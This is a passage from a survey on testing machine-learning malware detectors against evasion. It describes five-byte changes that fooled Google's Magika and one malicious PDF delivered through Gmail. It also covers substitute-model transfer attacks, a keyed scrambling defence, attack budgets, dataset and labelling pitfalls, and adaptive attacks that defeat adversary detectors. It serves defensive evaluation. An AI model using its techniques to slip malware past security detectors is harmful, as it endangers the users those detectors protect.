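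Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Five bytes is therefore 0.33% of what it reads, even though it is only about 0.00016% of a 3 MB file. Nasr and colleagues note that this is in line with attacks on other kinds of model, which typically change between 0.1% and 1% of the input. A byte budget should therefore come with the number of bytes that the model reads, or a detector that reads very little will look unusually fragile.

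With Gmail's permission, the researchers also ran one test of the whole Gmail system, in which an altered malicious PDF reached a second account they controlled. They had picked a sample that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they had to get it past other Gmail checks besides Magika. The test shows that such an attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked, because it used only one file.

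#### When the attacker has only substitutes

One defence against the attack is to retrain Magika and keep the new version private. Nasr and colleagues tested this defence with transfer attacks built on substitute models trained on similar data. With one substitute and ten changed bytes, 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with nearly all when the attacker had the model itself.

This protection weakened as the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them. A change that works on many models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. With enough substitutes, the attack worked almost as well as attacking the target directly.

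Giving the private model a different architecture, or changing which parts of each file it read, also made the attack harder. But attackers could raise their success rate above 90% by training up to 4,096 substitutes with different reading positions. They needed less computing if they first sent probe files to the target to narrow down the positions. Testers who counted only substitutes, or only queries, would have missed this combination.

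The defence that Google eventually deployed scrambles the input with a secret key before passing it to the model. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds. The model can still learn from lightly scrambled bytes, but substitute models trained with other keys learn different patterns. More rounds reduced accuracy considerably. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

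Against this defence, an attacker with 512 substitutes needed 50 changed bytes to succeed just 20% of the time.

| What the attacker has | Files tested | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | All 113 types, format ignored | 5 | 90% |
| The model itself | Seven types, format preserved | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute for a private model | All 113 types | 10 | 35% |
| 512 substitutes for the defended model | All 113 types | 50 | 20% |

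The attacker had access to the model in the second row but not in the last, so the improvement between them may not be due entirely to the defence. A better comparison for the last row is a private, undefended model attacked through many substitutes. That attack was almost as effective as one with access to the model, so most of the improvement probably comes from the scrambling.

The result applies only to attackers without the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can still fail against someone who has full access to the system or can make a very large number of queries. Changing enough bytes at random can also cause errors.

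### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The attack on Magika used gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom use them, because easier methods work.

Part of their evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" found only two, and "adversarial machine learning" only six. This evidence is weak because a victim may never learn how an attacker evaded a detector, or may not report it.

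The records of the commercial phishing detector are more informative. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers checked about 4,600 of them, stopping once they found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. The most common tricks included unusual styling of the company's name (25 pages), blurred logos (23) and cropping (20). Phishers have used methods like these for decades, and none requires gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure how any page was made without asking the attacker.

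Another problem is that the sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would exclude any attack that led to a confident "benign" verdict. The study is good evidence that simple tricks cause trouble for a commercial detector, but we can't use it to estimate how rare optimised attacks are. It also covers web pages rather than malware.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection systems, but it relies on the earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new observations of attackers.

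Nasr and colleagues agree with Gilmer and colleagues that optimised attacks have rarely been the easiest way for an attacker to reach a goal. But they argue that Gmail was an exception, because making malware that evades a specialised scanner is laborious, while fooling a public file-type model took a handful of bytes and a standard method. They add that an attacker could run a similar search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best.

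Their case is convincing for the version of Gmail they attacked, because the model was public, but it is less clear for a detector that attackers cannot copy. For comparison, *MiniMal* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a hard-label attack on two antivirus products, with up to 100 queries for each of 200 malicious files. It also tested a common file-compression tool that many malware authors already use and that involves no search.

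| Product | Optimised attack | Compression tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 79% evaded | 37% evaded |
| Avast | 35% evaded | 29.5% evaded |

The search more than doubled the success rate against ClamAV but added only 5.5 percentage points against Avast, a gain that an attacker might reasonably decide isn't worth the effort. The benefit of optimisation seems to depend on the detector, so a test should include a low-effort attack for comparison.

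A tester doesn't have to use the same attacks that real attackers use. If a gradient search finds a five-byte change that fools a model, the weakness exists, and someone could find it by luck or by random search. Gradients help the tester find it faster, but the result doesn't show that real attackers will find the same change with the resources they have.

Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. A tester can report such a defence as useful, as long as they give the white-box result beside it.

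### Where published budgets come from

Recent tests of Windows malware detectors use quite different budgets, and few of the researchers explain their figures with evidence about attackers.

Ponte and colleagues allow each attack up to 500 queries per file, with ten new variants in every round. They give no evidence that a real attacker could make 500 queries, or would stop there. Their limits on file changes vary by attack, from replacing part of a header to adding megabytes of content. One limit, an insertion of 4,096 bytes, has a technical basis. Inserted content must respect a file's alignment requirement for the program to load, and 4,096 bytes is the largest such requirement among their test files.

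*MiniMal* also uses 500 queries when testing machine-learning detectors, and lets the changes reach 1,000% of the original file's size. Both figures come from earlier research, which makes comparisons with that research easier, but the size limit doesn't fit the paper's own account of what attackers need. *MiniMal* argues that large changes are impractical because websites limit the size of uploads, and it cites a warning that programs may stop working once changes exceed six times the original size, which is well below the 1,000% limit.

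However, the researchers did vary both limits. Reducing the number of queries from 500 to 100 left the success rate above 98%, so the query limit had little effect. The size limit mattered more. When changes were limited to 100% of the original size, the attack still succeeded over 80% of the time, while the older attacks averaged below 15%. Testing only at 1,000% would have hidden most of that difference.

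The per-file query limit also leaves out what the attacker learned from other files. The attack records which changes have worked and tries those more often on later files. An attacker with only one file to disguise would start without that record, so the total number of queries matters as well as the maximum per file.

Li, Akil and Bertino limited file growth to 5%, the default setting in MalGuise. The default makes their results comparable with other uses of the attack, but they don't connect it to any limit that attackers face. They took the budget for their white-box test from research on image classifiers, and it isn't tied to any limit on malware authors either. The detector turns each program into an image, and the attack could change every pixel value by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255.

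| Test | Attacker sees | Search limit | Size limit | Basis for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponte and colleagues | Score | 500 queries per file | Varies by attack | No attacker evidence for the query limit; file format for one size limit |
| *MiniMal*, machine-learning detectors | Label | 500 queries per file | 1,000% of original size | Earlier research |
| *MiniMal*, antivirus products | Label | 100 queries per file | Not stated | Not stated |
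| Li, Akil and Bertino, MalGuise | Score | 240 search steps per file | 5% growth | Default settings; running time |
| Nasr and colleagues, public Magika | Whole model | No queries needed | Success reported by bytes changed | Public model matched the one in Gmail |

Only the Gmail study clearly justifies its assumption about the attacker with evidence from a deployed system. That evidence concerns what the attacker knows about the model, not how many bytes the attacker changes.

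A tester can base a realistic budget on the system that the detector protects. Suppose that a mail service closes an account after 20 blocked attachments, a new account costs $2, and the attacker is willing to spend $50. The attacker can then open 25 accounts and make about 500 failed queries. If the service closed accounts after five blocked attachments, the attacker could make only about 125. These figures are invented, but a company could replace them with figures from its own records, and anyone who disagreed with the budget could see which assumption to dispute.

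## Choosing the test files and the scoring rules

The same attack, with the same budget, can succeed often on one set of malware and rarely on another. Malware that scores just above the detection threshold needs a much smaller drop in score to evade detection than malware with a very high score. A tester therefore has to choose the files as carefully as the budget, and decide which files count towards the success rate.

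### Windows datasets and the missing programs

Many public Windows datasets contain feature vectors instead of programs. The first release of EMBER, which covers files from 2017 or earlier, contains features that Anderson and Roth extracted from 1.1 million programs, 300,000 of them unlabeled. The vectors are enough to train boosted trees and attack them in feature space. But a raw-byte detector needs the original bytes, and a tester needs the original program to check that an altered version still works.

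Testers who have only feature vectors must also judge which features an attacker could change. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked detectors trained on another Windows dataset, BODMAS. They allowed changes to only 17 of its 2,381 features, because changing the others might have broken the file.

Researchers can sometimes recover the programs. Datasets usually identify each file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and researchers with the right access can use the hash to download the file from VirusTotal. Ponte and colleagues recovered all but 8 of EMBER's 400,000 malicious programs and all but 50,006 of its 400,000 benign ones. If the missing benign programs are unusual, for example because few people use them, false positive rates measured on the rest may be too low.

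*SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) provides features for nearly 20 million Windows files. It also provides about 10 million malware files, which the researchers disabled by setting two header values to zero. Because these files don't run, a tester can't use them to check that an attack preserves behaviour. A raw-byte detector trained on them alongside ordinary benign programs might learn to recognise the zeros instead of the malware.

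EMBER2024 is much more recent. Joyce and colleagues collected its 3,238,315 files between September 2023 and December 2024. The files include Windows, Linux and Android programs as well as PDFs. The release contains the files' hashes and features, along with code for downloading the files from VirusTotal, but not the files themselves.

It also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. Boosted trees did much worse on these files than on the ordinary test set, although part of the drop in score comes from the much smaller proportion of malware in the challenge test. The challenge set is useful for finding blind spots, but it can't replace an evasion test because it has no unaltered version of each file, so the tester can't measure how much an attacker changed.

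### Where benign programs come from

Joyce and colleagues write that they are still legally unable to distribute benign files. Most commercial software is copyrighted, and a licence to use a program doesn't usually include permission to distribute it. Researchers therefore often collect their own benign files. Huang and colleagues took programs from a virtual machine and assumed they were benign. Li and colleagues, who tested the detector designed for monthly updates, used 16,000 files from clean Windows installations and common applications.

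If the benign files come from one source and the malware from another, a classifier can learn to tell the sources apart. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on Android in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. They collected benign and malicious apps from both Google Play and other app markets, then trained detectors on different combinations. They evaluated each detector by its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect).

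DREBIN scored 0.776 when all the apps came from Google Play. When one class came from Google Play and the other from different markets, the score rose to 0.899. It fell to 0.082 when the researchers swapped the sources in the test set, so the detector had mostly learned where the apps came from. An evasion test on such a detector would be hard to interpret, because an attack might succeed just by adding content typical of the benign apps' source.

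### Android datasets

Researchers can get Android apps more easily, including benign ones. AndroZoo, a repository that collects apps from many markets, holds more than 25.8 million apps from over 12 years. Researchers have to choose the apps, dates and labels for a test set themselves. Benign and malicious apps are also spread differently across the markets, with about 95% of the benign apps appearing on Google Play but only about 30% of the malicious ones.

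Chow and colleagues created Hypercube to avoid such problems. *DRMD* (2025), which tests a detector based on reinforcement learning, uses the original release of 159,839 apps. In *More Is Never Less* (2026), Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro use an extended release of 224,965 apps, all from Google Play. They call Hypercube the least biased public dataset for Android malware detection that they know of, though Cavallaro helped create it.

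A test might not use the apps even when they are available. Herzog and colleagues worked out each attack's effect from feature changes that earlier researchers had computed, instead of rebuilding every app.

| Dataset | Size | Period | Main limit for evasion tests | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2017 | 1.1 million Windows files | 2017 or earlier | Old; contains no programs | Anderson and Roth |
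| SOREL-20M | Nearly 20 million Windows files | About 2019 | Malware disabled | Harang and Rudd |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million files in six formats | September 2023 to December 2024 | Programs require VirusTotal access | Joyce and colleagues |
| Speakeasy | 125,921 Windows files | Collected in January and April 2022 | Unreliable dates; seven malware families | Ponte and colleagues |
| AndroZoo | Over 25.8 million Android apps | More than 12 years | Tester must choose the sample | Chow and colleagues |
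| Hypercube, original | 159,839 Android apps | 2021 to 2023 | About 10% malware, so fewer files to attack | *DRMD* |
| Hypercube, extended | 224,965 Android apps | 2021 to 2024 | Google Play only | Herzog and colleagues |

### Training on the past and testing on the future

If a tester splits files at random, the classifier can train on malware newer than the malware in the test, an advantage a real detector never has. *TESSERACT* (2018) proposed constraints to prevent this and related errors in Android research. As Chow and colleagues summarise them, the training files must be older than the test files, the benign and malicious files must cover the same periods, and the test set must have a realistic share of malware, about 10% for Android.

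EMBER2024 meets the first two constraints. Its training set covers 52 weeks and its test set the next 12, with equal numbers of benign and malicious files each week. This class ratio is far from realistic. It doesn't affect the detection rate or the false positive rate, but it makes the share of alarms that are correct much higher than it would be in practice.

Ponte and colleagues split their EMBER files at random and took the malware for their evasion test from the resulting test set. They acknowledge that a random split favours the detectors, which are most confident about files from their training period.

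A common summary of performance over time is the area under time, or AUT. With N test periods and an F1 score of f(k) in period k,

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2

The formula does not weight periods by the number of files they contain. Ponte and colleagues give an example with two periods, one with 2 files and an F1 score of 0, the other with 100 files and a score of 0.8. The AUT is 0.4, but an average weighted by the number of files is 0.78. But with weighting, one large period can dominate the result. In their own data, the latest of ten periods contains 43% of the files.

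The choice of split can also change which detector ranks first. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year of the Android dataset Transcendent and tested them on the next. The table compares DREBIN with MalScan, a detector that represents each app as a graph.

| Test year | DREBIN (AUT) | MalScan (AUT) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
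| **Mean** | **0.72** | **0.56** |

A researcher who tested only on data from 2018 would have concluded that MalScan was better. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits. The same precaution makes sense for attack success rates.

### Why file dates are unreliable

A split by time needs reliable dates. An Android app can have a creation date in its code file, an upload date from each market, and the dates on which AndroZoo and VirusTotal first received it. Attackers can easily change the creation date, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Even a correct creation date can mislead, because old malware keeps circulating.

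Chow and colleagues compared the other dates for about 430,000 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. The VirusTotal dates matched the upload dates poorly, and for malware in 2023 they were no closer than randomly chosen later dates. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend using upload dates to represent a market.

Windows programs have no single market that records upload dates. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the 2018 release of EMBER gives only a coarse estimate of when each malware file was first detected. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues used the date each file was first submitted to VirusTotal and retrieved each report within 24 hours. This date reliably shows when VirusTotal first received a file, but not how long the file had already been circulating.

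Ponte and colleagues had more trouble with Speakeasy, which they used to test how detectors age. Only 33% of the programs in their analysis were on VirusTotal. They state that 7% of those had a "first seen" date, but the counts in their appendix give 16% (2,306 of 14,137). All the programs on VirusTotal had a first submission date, but for 45% of them that date fell after Speakeasy's creator had collected the files.

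Ponte and colleagues resorted to dating each program by its internal timestamp, which malware authors can change. They removed dates that were impossibly early or late, but this wouldn't catch a plausible false date. The best detectors' scores rose and fell from period to period instead of declining steadily. The researchers suggest that false dates or small samples may be responsible, so the results are weak evidence about how quickly any detector ages.

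### Packed files and uncertain labels

A packed program's code is compressed or encrypted and restored only when the program runs. A static detector scans the packed version, and an attack that changes the packed data may stop the program from unpacking. To avoid damaging files, Ponte and colleagues ran their evasion test on 5,000 programs that the tool Detect It Easy had not identified as packed. The precaution is sensible, but the results may not apply to packed malware.

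EMBER2024 has packer tags that could help a tester measure the difference, but only about 6% of its malicious files have one. The tags come from the names in antivirus reports, so a file without a tag may still be packed.

Labels are uncertain as well, because most researchers take them from the number of antivirus products on VirusTotal that flag a file. Their thresholds vary widely:

- Joyce and colleagues require five products with no known relationship to one another.
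- Herzog and colleagues label Hypercube apps as malware after two detections, while *DRMD* requires four.
- For one of their datasets, Huang and colleagues use files that at least 40 products flagged as malicious, and accept files as benign only if none did.

A high threshold reduces labelling errors but removes malware that is hard to recognise. In AndroZoo, a threshold of 4 excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one product flags. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt one Android dataset with a threshold of 2 instead of 15, a detector's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77. On a second dataset, the threshold made no clear difference. They recommend a threshold of 2, the lowest that earlier research had found to be stable.

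For an evasion test, a threshold of 40 detections probably selects malware with high scores, which makes the detector look harder to evade. A low threshold can make it look easier to evade, because if some of the "malware" is really benign, the test may count a correct verdict as a successful attack. A tester can check for both effects by reporting attack success rates separately for files with few and many detections.

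Labels assigned too early can also be wrong. Every file in the EMBER2024 challenge set had no detections at first, so a researcher working immediately would have labelled all 6,315 benign. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days and scanned suspected benign files again.

### Which files count towards the success rate

The attack success rate is the share of initially detected malware that evades detection after the attack. Detectors differ in which malware they initially detect, so their success rates can have different denominators.

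Suppose a test set contains 100 malicious files, 60 of them obvious and 40 borderline. Model A detects all the obvious files and 30 of the borderline ones. Model B detects only the obvious files. The attack then evades Model A on 6 obvious and 24 borderline files, and Model B on 12 obvious files.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Evaded after the attack | 30 | 12 |
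| Success rate on the model's own detections | 33% | 20% |
| Success rate on the 60 files both models detect | 10% | 20% |
| Still detected, out of all 100 files | 60% | 48% |

On the files that both models detect before the attack, the attack succeeds twice as often against Model B as against Model A. Model A also detects more malware after the attack. Model B looks more robust when each model is scored on its own detections, but only because it had already missed the files that were easiest to disguise.

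Published tests use different denominators for the attack success rate. Herzog and colleagues attack only the malware that each detector caught that month, whereas Yang and colleagues count all the malware in the initial training set, including any that the classifier missed before the attack. Their success rates aren't comparable, even if the attacks and budgets are the same.

### A common set of malware

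Li and colleagues solve the denominator problem by attacking only malware that every model in the comparison detects. They set each model's threshold separately for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and build a common set of malware for each combination of rate and test month.

The detector they study, AdvDA, is an image-based neural network designed for concept drift, the gradual change in software that makes older training data less useful. Its training minimises

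L_old + 0.5 × L_new + 0.02 × D

where L_old and L_new are the classification errors on older and newer files. D measures how easily a second network can tell older files from newer ones by looking at AdvDA's internal representation of them. Keeping D low encourages AdvDA to rely on features that remain useful over time.

The older malware dates from March to May 2024. Li and colleagues left out June to create a gap, then retrained the detector with 500 labelled files from July and tested it on files from August. They repeated this each month until December. The benign files had no dates, so they assumed benign software had not changed.

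They attacked the models with MalGuise, which alters the programs, and with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that alters only the images.

All eight defended models start from a trained AdvDA model and continue training on attacked versions of the newer files. Six train against PGD, three with the 2-step limit on pixel changes and three with the 8-step limit. The three models for each limit differ in whether the older files are left unchanged, attacked to cause classification errors, or attacked to change the model's output as much as possible. The other two train on malware altered by MalGuise, one with only the newer malware altered and the other with both older and newer malware altered.

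The table gives averages over the five test months. The success and detection rates are also averages over the three false positive rates.

| Model | PGD success, 8-step limit | MalGuise success | Malware detected without an attack | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| PGD 2, older files unchanged | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 hours |
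| PGD 2, older files attacked to cause errors | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| PGD 2, older files attacked to change output | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 hours |
| PGD 8, older files unchanged | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 hours |
| PGD 8, older files attacked to cause errors | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| PGD 8, older files attacked to change output | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 hours |
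| MalGuise, newer files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, older and newer files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Training against PGD protected models only against changes up to about the size used in training. Models trained with a 2-step limit reduced the success rate of a 2-step attack from 100% to 28.6% if the older files were unchanged, and to less than 4% if those files were attacked too. The same models failed most of the time against an 8-step attack.

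Attacking the older files was therefore worthwhile for PGD but not for MalGuise, whose success rate fell by only 1.9 percentage points while the model lost more than half of its ability to detect unaltered malware. Li and colleagues recommend training on altered versions of the newer files only.

Neither type of training protected against the other attack. PGD still evaded both MalGuise-trained models every time. MalGuise's success rates against the PGD-trained models were between 10.2% and 15.0%, close to the 12.9% for the undefended model. The differences mean little, because the undefended model's rate varied from month to month, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest combining models trained against different attacks and raising an alarm if any of them detects malware, but this could increase false positives.

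### What the common set leaves out

The weakest detector largely determines which files are in a common set. The weakest here was the model trained on altered versions of both older and newer malware, which detected 31.3% of unaltered malware on average. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the common set for September had just 54 files, although the researchers had collected 1,337 malware samples that month. The largest common set, for November at a 2% rate, had 541 files.

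With 54 files, each evasion changes the success rate by almost two percentage points. If 3 of the 54 evaded detection, the measured rate would be 5.6%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 15%.

The common set also excludes most borderline malware, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, it leaves out the 30 borderline files that Model A detected, 24 of which evaded it after the attack. The 12.9% success rate against undefended AdvDA may therefore understate how often the attack succeeds on the malware that AdvDA detects in practice. Li and colleagues attribute the low rate to AdvDA's design. They confirmed that MalGuise evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time on the common set, which shows that the attack was working but not that it would be equally weak against AdvDA on borderline files.

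Comparisons across false positive rates have a similar problem. At a higher rate, every model detects more malware, so the common set grows. In September it grew from 54 files at 0.5% to 317 at 2%. A change in the success rate could come from the new threshold or from the new files. Testers can separate these effects by also reporting results at all three rates for the smallest set, since every model detects those files at the higher rates too.

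The thresholds are uncertain. Li and colleagues set them using benign files from the older data. If they split those files in the same proportions as the malware, they had about 2,000, and a false positive rate of 0.5% corresponds to only ten files. The EMBER2024 test set has 303,000 benign files, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to 303.

A common set is still the best basis for comparing models, but researchers should also report the share of all malware that each model still detects after the attack. This share is also comparable between models, and it includes the files that the common set leaves out. Adding a new model can shrink the common set, so researchers should publish the file hashes and each model's verdicts to let others recalculate the results.

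### What to report about data and thresholds

- **Files:** the dataset and release, the number of benign and malicious files, their sources, and how many files the tester could not obtain.
- **Form:** whether the attack changed working programs or only feature vectors, and how the tester checked that altered programs still worked.
- **Dates:** the type of date, the share of files without a reliable one, and the periods used for training and testing. Benign files need dates too.
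- **Splits:** results for several time splits, with the mean, the spread and the number of files in each period.
- **Labels:** the number of antivirus detections required for each label, the date of the last scan, and the share of files excluded as uncertain.
- **Exclusions:** how the tester identified packed files, and how many files were left out because of packing, size or format.
- **Thresholds:** the target false positive rate, the number of benign files used to set the threshold, and the rate measured on separate benign files from the test period.
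- **Detection before the attack:** each model's detection rate on all the test malware at the same threshold.
- **Success rates:** the numerator and denominator for each model's own detections and for the common set, with confidence intervals.
- **Detection after the attack:** the share of all the test malware that each model still detects.
- **Common set:** the models that define it, its size at each false positive rate, and the hashes of its files.

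## Making sure the test attack is as strong as its budget allows

Suppose a test attack evades a detector on 30 of 100 malicious files. An attacker with the same budget could disguise at least those 30. The other 70 may be impossible to disguise within that budget, or the test attack may have missed a change that works. The measured detection rate of 70% is therefore an upper bound on the detection rate against the strongest attack the budget allows, and a poor test attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

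To find the true rate, a tester would have to try every permitted change to every file. With 10,000 yes/no features, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten to flip. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, but not worst-case performance. They advise researchers who have built a defence to try as hard as possible to break it.

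The upper bound also assumes that the attacked samples match working programs, which a test in feature space doesn't establish.

### Fixed budgets and minimum changes

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide evasion attacks into two families. With f as the detector's malware score and d as the distance, they solve different problems:

- Fixed-budget attack: make f(x′) as low as possible, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.
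- Minimum-change attack: make d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to the detector labelling x′ benign.

PGD, the white-box attack that Li, Akil and Bertino used, is usually a fixed-budget attack. It repeatedly steps in the direction that most helps evasion, and moves the sample back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

A minimum-change attack gives results for every budget in one run. If the smallest evasive changes it finds for four files are 3, 8, 15 and 40 features, its success rate is 25% at a budget of 5, 50% at 10 and 100% at 40. A fixed-budget attack normally has to run again for each budget. But a minimum-change attack tends to stop just past the detection threshold, where a slight disturbance can undo the evasion.

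The quality of the search can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on image classifiers in which two older attacks designed to change few pixels often failed on defended models. The paper's own minimum-change attack succeeded almost every time on all the models.

### Attacks that ignore part of the defence

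Some defences add an adversary detector, a second model that flags samples that look altered. If the main classifier labels a sample benign but the detector flags it, the system can set the sample aside for analysis or treat it as malware. An oblivious attack targets only the main classifier, while an adaptive attack targets the whole defence and so must also keep the detector's score below the threshold for flagging.

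Carlini and colleagues think non-adaptive tests are of very limited use. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they test a cipher. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. One reason for insisting on adaptive attacks is gradient masking, where a defence stops an attack by giving it useless gradients but doesn't remove the evasive inputs, so a different method can still find them.

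*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-tested an image defence that assigns suspicious inputs to a separate rejection class. The original attack stopped too early and sometimes got stuck in that class, leaving the defence with 75% accuracy. With more steps and a new objective that avoided the rejection class, the attack reduced accuracy to 3%.

### Turning fractions into yes or no

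Gradient attacks make small adjustments to numbers, but a yes/no feature has no values between 0 and 1. The usual solution is to let the attack use fractions and round them afterwards, although rounding can make a successful attack fail.

The six-feature classifier from the first section gives the malicious application a score of 2.0 and labels anything at 0 or above as malware. The attacker can add a settings screen (weight −1.5), a widget (−1.0) and camera use (−0.5). Suppose a gradient attack sets these features to 0.9, 0.48 and 0.4.

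| Method | Settings screen | Widget | Camera | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.4 | −0.03 | Benign, but no such application exists |
| Rounding at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Malware |
| Random rounding, one possible result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Malware |
| Prioritised rounding | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Benign |

Rounding at 0.5 discards the widget because its value, 0.48, is just below the cut-off. Random rounding instead sets each feature to 1 with a probability equal to its fractional value. The attack evades the classifier only if rounding keeps both the settings screen and the widget, which happens 43% of the time (0.9 × 0.48). Five independent tries would succeed at least once about 94% of the time, but success is less likely when an attack needs many features at once.

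Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, introduced prioritised rounding. It starts from the original vector and flips features one at a time, beginning with those the attack changed most. It checks the detector's output after each flip and stops as soon as the sample evades detection. They write that the order also depends on each feature's importance, but their pseudocode sorts only by the size of the change.

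Prioritised rounding doesn't always find the smallest change. If the attack had assigned 0.7 to the settings screen, 0.75 to the widget and 0.8 to the camera, it would add all three, although the settings screen and widget are enough. A tester could catch this by trying to undo each flip afterwards.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compared rounding methods on two minimum-change attacks. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack minimises straight-line distance, while σ-zero minimises the number of changed features. The table shows success rates with no limit on the number of changes. DNN is an undefended neural network, and the other three models are defences described below.

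| Model | CW, best other rounding | CW, prioritised | σ-zero, best other rounding | σ-zero, prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | 49.45% | 100% | 94.88% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 26.10% | 68.36% | 78.64% | 85.95% |
| AT-MaxMA | 37.18% | 65.37% | 81.31% | 92.56% |
| PAD-SMA | 8.25% | 36.82% | 69.91% | 79.64% |

A tester who used CW with one of the older rounding methods would have concluded that the undefended network resisted at least half of the attacks. Rounding weakens CW most because CW spreads small changes over many features. Ten changes of 0.1 add up to a squared distance of only 0.1, compared with 1 for a single full flip, but rounding at 0.5 removes all ten.

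### An attack designed for yes/no features

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also designed a new minimum-change attack, σ-binary. Ideally it would minimise the Hamming distance, but that count jumps by one as soon as a feature changes at all and is flat everywhere else, so it gives a gradient method no direction. They replace it with a smooth approximation and minimise

L(x + δ) + (1/n) × the sum over all n features of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

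where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small positive constant. If σ is 0.01, for example, a change of 0.01 counts as about 0.01, a change of 0.1 as 0.5, and a full flip as 0.99. Ten changes of 0.1 now cost 5 in total, so the attack prefers one full flip.

The term L, the loss, measures how far the sample is from fooling the defence:

L = max(m − b, −κ₁) + C × max(h − τ, −κ₂)

Here m and b are the main classifier's scores for "malicious" and "benign", h is the adversary detector's score and τ is its threshold. The margins κ₁ and κ₂ limit how much the attack gains from fooling one model decisively while failing to fool the other. The attack searches for a weight C that balances the two parts.

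At each step, σ-binary follows the gradient, sets very small changes to zero and applies prioritised rounding. It saves the rounded vector if that vector evades the whole defence with fewer flips than the best one so far. Once the search settles, the attack varies the margins to explore both sides of the decision boundary, in case a nearby point gives a better result after rounding.

The tests used Malscan, a dataset of 23,196 Android applications from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi set aside a random 20% for testing and kept the 10,000 most common DREBIN features, leaving out some that are easy to modify. They ran up to 10,000 gradient steps on each of 3,104 malicious test applications. That number is puzzling because the test set should contain only about 2,300 malicious applications.

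They tested eight models: the undefended network, four that add an adversary detector to it, two that use adversarial training, and PAD-SMA, which uses both. In the table, any application flagged by an adversary detector counts as detected. Success rates are for σ-binary.

| Model | Defence | False positive rate | Oblivious, no limit | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, up to 50 | Adaptive, no limit |
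|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | None | 3.13% | – | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| KDE | Detector reads one layer of the network | 5.53% | 91.75% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | Detector reads all dense layers | 4.28% | 94.17% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% |
| DNN+ | Extra class for attacked samples | 6.22% | 61.37% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% |
| ICNN | Separate network reads the features | 10.63% | 97.91% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
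| AT-rFGSM | Adversarial training, one attack | 6.45% | – | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | Adversarial training, several attacks | 9.61% | – | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | Adversarial training and a detector | 10.43% | 3.32% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

Adding an adversary detector gave almost no protection to the four models without adversarial training. With up to ten changes, the adaptive attack succeeded about as often against them as against the undefended network.

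Results for PAD-SMA show how misleading an oblivious test can be. The oblivious attack fooled the defence's main classifier every time, but the adversary detector flagged 96.68% of the altered applications. Once the attack took that detector into account, its success rate rose from 3.32% to 94.56%.

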